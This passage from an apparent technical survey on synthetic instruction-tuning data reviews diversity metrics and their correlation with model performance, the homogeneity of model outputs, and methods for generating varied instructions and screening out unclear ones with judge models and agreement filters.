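| Log determinant | −13,800 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
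| NovelSum | 0.675 | 0.656 | 0.461 | 0 |

Average distance doesn't distinguish 100 examples from 10,000. Nearest-neighbor distance and the log determinant have the opposite problem, since they give a set with one copy of everything a score like that of a set of 100 examples. Only facility location and NovelSum decline gradually.

The next table gives the correlation of each measure with performance, averaged over the Pearson and Spearman coefficients.

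| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Log determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Average cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Evenness across topic clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Type-token ratio is the number of distinct tokens in a text divided by the total number. Yang and colleagues think it did poorly because nearly all instruction data has a rich vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that they calculated the ratio for each example separately and then averaged the results, which doesn't measure how examples differ from one another. A dataset of one example repeated 10,000 times scored higher than any of the ordinary datasets. Their other lexical measure, vocd-D, has the same flaw. The result is therefore weak evidence about measures such as ROUGE-L,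 which are calculated by comparing instructions with one another.

### Response length as a rival predictor

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, found that variety in the responses predicted performance better than variety in the instructions. They collected 117,000 instructions and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a new response to each, to keep quality similar. From these they built datasets of a fixed size that differed in variety, tuned Llama 2 7B on each, and had the same 70-billion-parameter model judge the tuned models' answers.

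Among the datasets of 10,000 examples, average response length had a correlation of 0.73 with performance. The entropy of the response tokens, which is high when many different tokens occur about equally often, had a correlation of 0.58. Among the measures of the instructions, Self-BLEU had the strongest correlation, at 0.42. Self-BLEU is the average word overlap between each text and the rest of the set, so it falls as variety rises. The researchers take the 0.42 as evidence that variety helps, so they presumably reversed the correlation's sign.

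### Whether raising a score improves the model

A diversity measure can correlate highly with model performance because of the datasets chosen for the comparison. Almost half of the Llama datasets in the NovelSum study contained repeated examples, and the most extreme was 10,000 copies of a single example. Any measure that detects extreme repetition will correlate with performance across such a collection, but those datasets can be rejected without NovelSum. In practice, it matters more whether NovelSum can rank plausible datasets.

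Yang and colleagues' results for five ways of choosing distinct examples from the full pool allow a rough check. Across those five averages, NovelSum's Pearson correlation with performance is about 0.8 for both models. That is encouraging, but five points are too few to be strong evidence. The same calculation for average cosine distance gives −0.07 with Llama and 0.81 with Qwen. Yang and colleagues also designed NovelSum after examining where the older measures failed on the Llama datasets, so the 0.90 for Qwen is probably a fairer estimate than the 0.97.

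Even a measure with a good correlation can mislead when it is used to select examples. One of the five methods accepts an example only if it is far enough from those already chosen, similar to Self-Instruct's rule but with embeddings. Compared with random selection, this method raised the average distance from 0.63 to 0.70 with Llama but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 75.5% to 72.6%. With Qwen, it beat random selection. Choosing for distance can also favor bad data. Yang and colleagues removed examples shorter than 256 tokens before they began because these were often poor and far from everything else, so a distance-based method would select them.

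Response length is a further complication. Wang, Shen and colleagues used several methods to choose 10,000 examples from 50,000, and measured the student's win rate on AlpacaEval and its average accuracy on knowledge, reasoning and coding benchmarks.

| Selection | Alpaca, win rate | Alpaca, benchmarks | UltraChat, win rate | UltraChat, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 21.6 | 57% | 22.6 |
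| Most varied, by gradients | 26% | 21.7 | 58% | 23.3 |
| Longest responses | 39% | 23.4 | 64% | 22.7 |

Selecting the longest responses beat selecting for variety on both win rates. The student models trained on them also wrote longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to prefer as a judge. On UltraChat the win rate rose by seven points while benchmark accuracy barely changed, so much of that gain may come from the judge's preference for length. If a more varied dataset also has longer responses, the effect of length can be mistaken for an effect of variety.

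Longer responses also mean more training, because the loss normally counts only response tokens. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by comparing groups of examples with roughly equal numbers of tokens. The best predictor of a group's value was its response ratio, which reflects how much of the text is answer rather than prompt.

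Recent papers report widely different correlations between performance and scores based wholly or partly on variety. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between variety and accuracy across seven synthetic mathematics datasets. Fidelity's correlation with accuracy was −0.67. This was not statistically significant, but seven datasets are too few to rule out a real relationship. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested 112 configurations for generating data to train safety detectors. Scores that combined variety with success and coherence had correlations of at most 0.49 with the detectors' performance.

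Experiments that deliberately change the variety of the data are better evidence. When Yang and colleagues selected examples to maximize NovelSum, the AlpacaEval score rose from 75.5% with random selection to 78.1%, and the MT-Bench score from 6.18 to 6.47 out of 10. Wang, Shen and colleagues' table suggests that selecting for variety helps more when the original data is repetitive, since it raised the win rate by eight points on Alpaca and by one on the more varied UltraChat.

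Li, Li and colleagues changed several kinds of variety separately. Going from the least to the most varied dataset of 10,000 examples had these effects, according to their fitted lines, on a scale where a random dataset scores 50:

| What became more varied | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Topics of the instructions | +2.4 |
| Task and intent tags of the instructions | +4.9 |
| Tokens in the instructions | −5.5 |
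| Tokens in the responses | +5.4 |

More topics and tasks helped, while a wider vocabulary in the instructions hurt. The benefit of varied response tokens remained when the experiment was repeated with responses of about 500 tokens in every dataset, so differences in length can't be the whole explanation. Length could still have an effect of its own, which this experiment couldn't test because length no longer varied. The benefit disappeared when examples were selected for variety in whole words instead of the model's tokens, which is hard to explain if a richer vocabulary is what helps.

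## Getting a model to write varied instructions

Suppose a pipeline sends a model the prompt "Write an instruction for an AI assistant" 1,000 times. Each reply is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. If requests for a short story have a 30% probability, about 300 replies will ask for one. A kind of instruction with a 0.1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Drawing more samples mostly adds more of the common kinds, such as short stories. To get more variety, the pipeline has to change the distribution through the sampling settings, the prompt or the model.

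### How similar the samples are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with ChatGPT, gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, and sampled 50 responses per query from each model. For the 25 models reported in detail, the 50 responses had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but that comparison exaggerates how repetitive the models are, because any two answers to the same query share a subject.

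When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models wrote 1,250 responses that formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Responses from different models to the same query had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Responses to paraphrased queries also had word-for-word overlaps, so rewording the generation prompt is unlikely to add much variety.

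Jiang and colleagues studied answers to open-ended queries, and a request to invent an instruction is also an open-ended query. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to writing instruction data in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, where they asked six models to write math problems for given school units. Problems for the same unit had an average similarity of 0.49 to 0.74, depending on the model. In a set of 1,477 problems from a human-written curriculum, the figure was 0.35.

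### Where the sameness comes from

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that models' responses were already very similar after instruction tuning, with similarity above 0.7 for most queries. Training on human preferences, a common explanation for narrow output, raised the similarity only modestly, as did reinforcement learning. The test used the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and four open models whose developers had released a version after each training stage.

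To find out whether instruction tuning was the cause, they tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used an image that the model might favor for them. The tuned model still had a favorite image for four of the five topics. Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and sampled 100 new metaphors for each:

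| Image in the added metaphor | How often the tuned model used it |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favorite | 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| An unrelated food, as in "time is a sandwich" | Failed to take hold |

They conclude that tuning can amplify sameness but not introduce it. That is a little too strong, because the sandwich did take hold after five to seven copies of the example.

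Base models also repeated the same few images under some prompts. When the prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's images ranged from rubber bands to worms. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it used a river 87% of the time. The most common image sometimes changed with tuning. For nostalgia, it was a time machine in the base model and a photograph in the tuned model. But the tendency to repeat a few images seems to come from pretraining, and a prompt that sounds like an assistant brings it out. The evidence covers only one kind of task and five topics, but it suggests that a base model with a plain prompt may generate more varied text than an assistant, though less reliably.

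### Sampling temperature

A model gives each possible next token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ. The temperature *T* controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at temperature *T* = 1, they have about 70%, 22% and 7% at *T* = 2. Many pipelines also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a set limit. With a limit of 0.9, only the first token would remain at *T* = 1.

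Temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it tends to change the wording more than the idea. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are far less likely than the top one. Even so, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Higher temperatures also tend to produce incoherent text, and one unlikely token can put a wrong number or name into an otherwise sound instruction.

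### Rotating the examples in the prompt

Self-Instruct put a different set of eight instructions in each prompt. Changing the examples changes the whole distribution of the model's output, including its format and subject. When Fortier and colleagues replaced their three example metaphors with ones about nature, the base model's metaphors shifted toward images of mist, seeds and fog.

Rotating the examples in the prompt makes the new instructions only slightly less valid if the examples are sound, but the new instructions still resemble the examples. Conventional examples can even make the output more uniform, while unusual ones make it moderately less uniform. The pool of examples therefore needs to be large and varied.

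### Lists of topics and task types

A list of topics can make a model write about subjects it would otherwise rarely cover. In *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026) started with terms for Japanese industries, financial products and related technologies, and had a model expand them into subtopics. For each subtopic, the model wrote open-ended questions, calculations, creative writing tasks and multiple-choice questions. It then rewrote these by adding context, changing the format or moving to a related topic. After filtering, removing near-duplicates and adding questions from public datasets, they had 1.44 million examples.

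Tuning on this data raised gpt-oss-20b from 66.9 to 69.6 on a benchmark of financial knowledge. The Qwen3 14B base model scored 70.7 after tuning, slightly below the 71.0 of Qwen's own tuned version. These comparisons test the whole pipeline, including the 120-billion-parameter teacher, so they don't show how much the lists contributed.

Lists add variety in subject and task, but they cover only what their author or the model included. They also produce mismatched subjects and tasks, such as a calculation about a topic that has no numbers.

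### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imagined user. Changing the persona can change the reason for a request, the knowledge behind it and its tone. A nurse on night shifts and a parent of a newborn might both ask about sleep, but they need different advice.

In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived personas from web documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 read a document, invented a user with a reason to ask for help, and wrote that user's request. Its prompts included worked examples from a pool of 29,000 difficult instructions written by people. A larger Llama model scored each new instruction on seven criteria, such as specificity. The researchers discarded any that met fewer than three and kept a million.

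This was the most varied of the synthetic datasets they compared, as measured by embeddings. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 tuned on it had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 18.9%, compared with 18.5% for a model tuned on ten times as much data from MAmmoTH2, another web-based dataset. The personas came from the documents, so the two sources of variety are hard to separate.

A persona can lead the model to write a request that such a person would never make. It can also have no effect beyond an opening like "As a nurse, I would like to know". And if the persona influences the response but doesn't appear in the instruction, the student model learns to tailor its responses to facts that aren't in its prompt.

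### Source documents

Giving the model a different document each time varies the facts and subjects, but the model may still ask the same obvious kind of question about each one. Li, Lu and Zhao (2025), in *SELF-FOVEATE*, address this by having the teacher read each text in three ways:

- It picks out a detail, such as the name of a processor, and writes a question with that detail as the answer.
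- It combines details from different parts of the text into a question about how they are related.
- It finds a metaphor, rhetorical question or similar device and turns that passage into an instruction.

The teacher then replaces any instruction that the text can't answer, using a different random set of successful instructions as examples on each attempt.

On encyclopedia passages from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, a diversity score based on word overlap rose from 0.593 with a one-step prompt to 0.665. The embedding-based score rose only from 0.838 to 0.851, so variety increased more in wording than in meaning. A Llama 3.1 8B model tuned on the more varied data answered 49.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 38.4% when tuned on data from the one-step prompt.

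Leaving out any one of the three readings lowered recall from 0.484 to between 0.274 and 0.344. Those scores are below the one-step prompt's 0.367, which is surprising if each reading adds something useful. The reduced datasets may also have been smaller.

### FineInstructions

Instead of having a model invent kinds of request, Patel and colleagues took them from real users and used documents to supply the content. FineInstructions works as follows:

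1. The researchers collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing datasets. They removed harmful queries and overlaps with benchmarks, which left about 18 million.
2. A model with 1 billion parameters turned each query into a template by replacing its specific parts with descriptions. For example, one template asks what effects "a medical or psychological condition" has. The model also described the kind of document that could fill the template and answer the question.
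3. An embedding model matched documents to these descriptions, accepting any pair with a similarity above 0.865. Each document had one embedding for the whole text and five for different parts of it, so that the questions would not all concern the same passage.
4. The program sampled six matching templates per document. It weighted them so that the mix of short and complicated templates resembled real chat logs.
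5. A 3-billion-parameter model filled in each template and wrote the answer, at least 80% of which had to be quoted from the document. To save computing time, it wrote only the first and last words of a long quotation, and a program inserted the rest.
6. A judge model rated each pair from 1 to 5. Only pairs that scored 4 or 5 stayed.

The pipeline made 1.08 billion instructions from one large web corpus, using 4.3 million different templates. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions. The number of templates used grew roughly as the 0.24th power of the number of documents, so ten times as many documents would use only about 1.7 times as many templates.

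Quoting limits how many facts the model can invent, but it also preserves faults in the source. In the example about the effects of diabetes, the answer comes from a mailing list and keeps the misspelling "xerosomia". Patel and colleagues report that complicated templates are often hard to match and fill in.

To test the data, they pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same corpus, with about 300 billion tokens each. MixEval is a collection of benchmark questions. The last column gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons in which a judge preferred the FineInstructions model.

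| Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | FineInstructions win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8 | 18.4 | 65.1% |
| Documents with generated questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC, a mix of synthetic tasks | 24.5 | 16.7 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | |

On a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, the MixEval score rose from 17.8 with the original documents to 31.7.

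Part of this advantage probably comes from practice at answering questions rather than from better knowledge. On the larger corpus, the FineInstructions model answered 20.9% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 20.4% for the model trained on the original documents, but on questions about a given passage it scored 38.0%, compared with 13.6%. On the smaller corpus, however, the FineInstructions model also did better on trivia, scoring 13.2% compared with 3.2%. Since all the models were trained from scratch, the results don't show how well the data would work for fine-tuning an existing model.

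The judge's contribution is less clear. On the larger corpus, filtering left the MixEval score almost unchanged (33.3 without it, 33.0 with it), but the filtered version won 61.4% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval. On the smaller corpus, it won only 46.5%.

### Several generator models

Models share many habits but differ in others. In the metaphor experiment, the Llama base model tended to compare time to a river, while the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models tended to compare it to a thief. All three tended to compare doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

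Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, compared several ways to make model-written comments more varied, using 35 models from nine providers and about 7,500 YouTube videos. Changing one model's sampling settings did not significantly increase variety. Using up to 15 models per video helped more. Giving a single model a list of themes and attitudes to write about increased the variety of content and wording even further, and using more models with the list helped only modestly. Using several models worked best for humor, emotion and similar qualities, although the proportions matched those in human comments less well.

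The benefit of extra models rose sharply at first and then leveled off. Models from the same provider were more alike, so three models from three companies should add more than three versions of one model. The loss in validity depends on the weakest model, since each model makes its own typical errors.

### Asking for many candidates with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the model is prompted to give a set of candidates in one reply, with an estimated probability for each. Tan and colleagues tested it with a prompt for 20 possible responses sampled from the full distribution. The earlier candidates are in the model's context when it writes the later ones, which makes repetition easier to avoid. The probabilities are generated text, not the model's actual probabilities, so they are at best a rough guide to which candidates are unusual.

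For math problems, the method reduced the average similarity for all six models. The human-written problems scored 0.35.

| Model | One problem per reply | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.42 |

By this measure, Gemini was as varied as the curriculum. But Tan and colleagues also classified what each problem asked students to do. About 49% of the human problems were plain computation, compared with 81% of those generated with ordinary prompting. Verbalized sampling and a similar prompt for varied responses lowered the latter share only to 64%. Problems that ask students to analyze someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained very rare.

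Much of the new variety was in surface details such as numbers. When the researchers replaced names and numbers with placeholders, a quarter to a half of the reduction in word overlap disappeared for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. With Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap increased.

All these scores cover only problems that passed checks for clarity, relevance and solvability, so they don't show how many unusable candidates the method produces. A prompt that names the missing task types addresses the gap more directly than one that asks for variety in general.

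### Optimizing for variety over several rounds

Another option is to measure variety during generation and use the result to guide the next attempt. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, did this for function calling, where a model turns a request into a command for another program. For example, "How much is Apple stock worth?" might become a call to a price function with the argument AAPL.

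Their pipeline first chooses a function and varied arguments, then writes a matching request:

1. The model writes several candidates that should differ from existing requests.
2. A filter rejects candidates that are unrealistic or don't match the call.
3. A program scores each candidate by how much it would add to the diversity of the existing set, as QDIT does when it selects examples.
4. The model reads the scores and rejections, and writes new instructions for generating the next candidates.
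5. After the last round, the best valid candidates join the set.

The program repeats the scoring with several measures of wording, grammar and meaning, and combines the rankings rather than the raw scores.

The pipeline produced much more varied arguments than repeated prompting did. In samples of 20 values, such as currencies, repeated prompting at temperature 1 produced an average entropy of 1.85 or 2.35, depending on the argument types, which is equivalent to about four or five equally common groups. The pipeline reached 4.32, the maximum for 20 values. In a manual check of 100 requests from each dataset, the pipeline's data was about as correct as two existing datasets, ToolACE and APIGen.

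Greenstein and colleagues then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their 1,793 examples and, for comparison, on samples of the same size from ToolACE and APIGen. The model tuned on their examples scored 85.2% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 77.8% for ToolACE and 77.1% for APIGen. It did slightly worse than both at recognizing requests that no available function could fulfill. The datasets also differ in their functions and the wrong options they include, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

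For requests that need several calls, varying every call raised the diversity scores but produced too many implausible combinations. The final pipeline varies only one call per request and fills in the others to match it.

### A grid of 400 cells

A small project can combine several of these methods in a grid. With 20 topics, 5 task types and 4 personas, there are 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 cells. Ten instructions per cell would make a dataset of 4,000. The prompt for one cell might be:

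> Topic: household budgets. Task type: comparing options. User: a student who has just moved away from home.
>
> Write five requests that this user might really send to an AI assistant. Each should involve a different decision. Include every fact needed to answer. Do not repeat the requests listed below. If the topic, task and user do not fit together, write NONE.

Choosing cells at random would fill the grid unevenly. After 400 random draws, about 147 cells would still be empty. It is better to work through the grid in rounds:

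1. Visit every cell once, in random order, before returning to any of them.
2. Screen the candidates and count only those that pass toward the cell's ten.
3. Return to the unfinished cells, listing their accepted instructions in the prompt.
4. Drop a cell if the model writes NONE repeatedly or if 50 candidates have failed to fill it.

Counting accepted instructions rather than candidates matters because some cells are harder to fill. If 80% of candidates pass in one cell and 40% in another, generating ten candidates for each would leave eight instructions in the first and four in the second. Getting ten accepted instructions takes about 13 candidates in the first and 25 in the second. Dropping cells that are impossible to fill is better than lowering the standard for them, even though it leaves gaps in the grid.

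An even grid of task types and topics may still be far from what users ask. If writing code is one of five task types and programming is one of 20 topics, coding tasks make up 20% of the data, but 95% of them are about topics other than programming, such as gardening or wedding speeches. Real requests are also unevenly distributed. Of the open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues collected, 58% involved creative content and 15% brainstorming, with some queries counted under several types.

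Starting from real queries doesn't guarantee a realistic mix of instructions either. Nearly half of the queries collected for FineInstructions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but these led to at most 1% of the final instructions. A set of search questions made up about a seventh of the queries but led to half of the instructions. The available documents and the matching step changed the proportions.

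One compromise is to give part of the dataset to an even grid and the rest to cells in proportion to real use. If *q*₍c₎ is the share of real queries that belong to cell *c*, the target for that cell in a dataset of *N* instructions is

$$n_c = N\left[\frac{1-\lambda}{400} + \lambda q_c\right]$$

where *λ* is the part that follows real use. With *N* = 4,000 and *λ* = 0.5, a cell that no real query falls into gets 5 instructions, and one with 2% of real queries gets 45. The shares have to come from whole cells. Multiplying separate shares for topics, tasks and personas would assume that they are independent, and would again assign coding tasks to gardeners.

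## Removing unclear and unreasonable instructions

Any method that makes a model write varied instructions will also yield some that nobody can answer properly. Screening removes these. The main faults are:

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incomprehensible | Output the sentence of which the list is correct than | It describes no task |
| Missing its input | Translate the paragraph below into French | No paragraph follows |
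| Open to several readings | List the five largest cities in Georgia | Georgia is both a country and a US state |
| False premise | Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize? | She accepted it |
| Contradictory | Write a four-line poem of at most ten words, with at least five words in each line | Four such lines need at least 20 words |
| Beyond the model's abilities | Phone my dentist and move my appointment to Friday | A text-only model can't make calls |
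| Refers to an unseen text | According to the passage, why did the author leave Vienna? | Only the model that wrote the question had the passage |

An instruction with a missing input and one that refers to an unseen text both leave the student model without text it needs, but the repairs differ. The translation request never had a paragraph to translate, so someone has to write one. The question about Vienna came from a real passage, which the pipeline can attach.

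An instruction can be open-ended without being ambiguous. "Write a poem about the sea" has countless correct responses, but readers would mostly agree on which responses are correct. The Georgia request is ambiguous because a list that satisfies one reader is wrong for another. Unnatural Instructions contains another ambiguous example, which asks whether the statement that Santa Claus lives at the North Pole is true or false. The answer is given as False, although True is correct within the story.

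An instruction can also make sense but be unreasonable because no one would ask it. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the number of years between a Mughal prince's sentencing in 1661 and a book's publication in 1980. The answer, 319, is of no use to anyone.

### What the first audits found

Wang and colleagues had one of their own team check 200 instructions from the 2022 Self-Instruct dataset, each with one input and output. Faults were most common in the outputs. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%.

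Honovich and colleagues checked 200 core examples from Unnatural Instructions and assigned each faulty one to a single category. Instructions were incomprehensible in 4.5% of the examples, inputs did not match the task in 17.5%, and outputs were incorrect in 21.5%. The remaining 56.5% were correct. Self-Instruct reported 54% in its own check of 200 examples, and with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

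In both datasets, fewer than one instruction in ten was bad when read alone, but about a fifth of the examples had a problem with the instruction or its input. Screening therefore needs to check each instruction together with its input.

Honovich and colleagues argue that many faulty examples are still informative. In one, the instruction refers to a list of countries and capitals, but the input contains only a clue about a capital city on two continents. They accept the output, "Istanbul, Turkey", as fitting the clue, but Istanbul isn't a capital. A student model trained on this example would learn to ignore both a missing list and a false description.

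### Length and keyword rules

Simple rules take almost no compute, but they match words rather than meaning. For example, Self-Instruct's rule against instructions that mention pictures would remove "Paint a picture of daily life in ancient Rome", even though a text model can do this. It would also keep "What does the chart show?", which a text model can't answer. The rule makes no sense for a student model that can read images.

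A more useful rule would flag instructions that contain words such as "below", "the following" or "the passage" when the input is empty. It would also flag valid questions such as "Why do desert temperatures fall below zero at night?", so it should send flagged instructions to a judge model rather than delete them.

### Yes-or-no questions to a judge model

A judge model can read the instruction and decide whether it is clear. The prompt needs to list the faults, describe what the student can do, and stop the judge from rejecting instructions merely because they are hard:

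> Below are an instruction and its input, if it has one. Do not answer the instruction. Decide whether a careful person could tell what it asks for and answer it using the text shown and general knowledge. Reply with one code.
>
> A: The wording makes no sense.
> B: The input it needs is missing.
> C: It has two sensible readings that need different answers.
> D: It assumes something false.
> E: Its requirements contradict each other.
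> F: It needs something the assistant cannot do. The assistant can only read and write text.
> G: It refers to a text that is not shown.
> OK: None of these.
>
> After any code except OK, quote the words that cause the problem. If you cannot quote any, reply OK. Do not reject an instruction because it is difficult, unusual, open-ended or badly spelled.
>
> Instruction: How many days are in the month?
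> Input: none

A good reply labels the instruction C and quotes the ambiguous words, "the month". A reply of OK, reasoning that most months have 30 or 31 days, would be wrong. It would also be wrong to label "Write a poem about the sea" C because the poem could be about storms or fishing, since that freedom doesn't make the instruction ambiguous. Each code is a yes-or-no question with its own label, so the pipeline can repair instructions with some faults and delete those with others.

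*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter yes-or-no judge on questions and answers about German law. GPT-4 read a section of a statute and up to five question-answer pairs. It approved a pair only if the question was clear and specific, the section answered it, and the answer added nothing from outside the section. It also gave a one-sentence reason for each verdict.

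| Type of question | Before screening | After screening | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the section states | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| A client's question in everyday language | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| A short scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| A scenario involving several sections | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| Total | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

The rejection rate was highest for short scenarios. Bashir and colleagues describe the rejections as concentrated in the two easiest types, but those types made up three quarters of the candidates and only two thirds of the rejections. The zero in the fourth row is suspicious because the printed prompt describes a single section of one statute, the civil code, so the judge may have been poorly equipped to find faults in questions about several. Bashir and colleagues instead take the zero as a sign that the judge tends not to reject these rare questions.

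The judge rejected unsupported answers and repeated pairs as well as unclear questions, so the overall rejection rate doesn't measure how many questions were unclear. The repetition rule rejects any pair that closely resembles another in the same batch, so a judge that follows it literally will discard both instead of keeping one.

Bashir and colleagues did not measure how often the judge was wrong. Training on the screened data raised Gemma 3 12B's score on open questions about the German civil code from 36.8% to 76.4%, while training on a simpler, unscreened dataset raised it only to 46.6%. But the two datasets also contained different types of questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screening.

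### A two-step screen with a scored rubric

A rubric gives partial credit, so researchers can adjust how strict a pipeline is. Li and colleagues used one in a pipeline that combines facts from Wikipedia into new questions. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the questions, and both it and Qwen3.5-397B judged them.

The judges first apply three tests that a question must pass:

1. **The answer must not appear in the question.** A question fails if it names the Jammu and Kashmir State Film Development Corporation and asks which territory's cinema it promotes.
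2. **The answer must be verifiable.** "What is the most beautiful color?" fails.
3. **The answer must not be clearly wrong.** It fails only if the judge is certain of the error, so an answer marked "unknown" passes.

Questions that pass all three are scored out of 12:

| Criterion | Points | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| Educational significance | 0–4 | Trivial content |
| Specificity | 0–2 | No particular person, place or event |
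| Logic of the question | 0–2 | A contradictory, unclear or forced question |
| Link between question and answer | 0–2 | An answer that doesn't follow |
| Supporting facts and reasoning diagram | 0–2 | Irrelevant facts or a disconnected diagram |

The pipeline drops any question that scores zero on any criterion and keeps the rest if the two judges' total scores average at least 8. Totals of 9 and 7 are just enough. If a judge gives a question 4, 2, 0, 2 and 2, the pipeline drops it despite the total of 10, because it scored zero on logic.

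This is only partly a screen for clarity. A question can score 1 on each of the last four criteria and still reach 8 if it gets full marks for educational significance. The example given to the judges for full marks is also odd, because it combines unrelated facts in a similar way to the rubric's examples of poor logic. It asks which state is a historical hub for both car manufacturing and the recording studio of a soul singer such as Anita Baker.

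In one run, 834,624 of 2,161,357 generated questions (39%) had a defect. Most defects were in the question or the answer, but some were in the supporting facts or diagrams. The prompt for writing the questions already included the same three tests and told the model to discard any question that failed. The high defect rate suggests that a separate screen is needed even when the model is asked to check its work while writing.

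Screening was also much faster than generation. A machine with eight processors screened 15,700 questions an hour but generated only 2,075. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without the filter and tested it on six sets of factual questions. The filter raised accuracy from 21.7% to 22.8%, a small improvement that appeared on all six sets.

### Agreement among repeated answers

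Another way to test an instruction is to answer it several times and see whether the answers agree. Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS2-INSTRUCT*, had Qwen2.5-72B write questions in the style of seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields. The same model then answered each question *N* times. If *a*ₘ is the final answer in reply *m*, the agreement on instruction *I* is

$$A(I) = \max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_m = a]$$

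where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The filter keeps the instruction if *A*(*I*) is at least *τ*, and the most common answer becomes the response. Xu and colleagues used five replies at a temperature of 0.7, with *τ* = 3/5. They reason that a model is unlikely to repeat the same mistake, so conflicting answers suggest that the question is ambiguous or badly worded.

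Suppose the filter gets these replies:

| Instruction | Final answers | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many days are in the month? | 30, 31, 30, 31, 28 | 2/5 | Dropped |
| How many days are in March? | 31, 31, 31, 31, 31 | 5/5 | Kept |
| In how many ways can 18 dominoes cover a 6-by-6 board, if rotations and reflections count separately? | 6,728, 4,096, 6,728, 5,184, 924 | 2/5 | Dropped |

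The filter is right about the first two but wrong about the third. The domino question is clear, and its answer is 6,728. The filter doesn't distinguish questions that are unclear from those that are hard for the model. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers never match, the problem has a 32% chance of passing. Sampling more replies would lower that chance, because agreement would settle near 40%, below the threshold.

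A teacher that is right 40% of the time would often supply a wrong response, and the filter keeps the student from training on it by dropping the pair. Replacing the response is better because it also keeps the instruction. A pipeline can send rejected instructions to a clarity judge and pass the clear ones to a stronger teacher. For the domino problem, a short program can supply the answer by counting the arrangements.

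The filter doesn't work for open-ended requests. Five good poems about the sea will all be different, and none has a final answer to extract. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by using only tasks with short, checkable answers. For other tasks, a pipeline could compare interpretations instead. The teacher would interpret the request five times, in one sentence each time, and a judge would check whether the interpretations describe the same task. For the Georgia request, some interpretations might name the country and others the state. The check would still miss the ambiguity if the teacher assumed the US state every time.

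A bad question can also pass by chance if there are few possible answers. Suppose a question is so unclear that the teacher picks an answer at random:

| Possible answers | Chance that at least three of five replies agree |
|---|---|
| Two, such as yes or no | 100% |
| Three, such as yes, no or maybe | 63% |
| Four, as in many multiple-choice tests | 41% |

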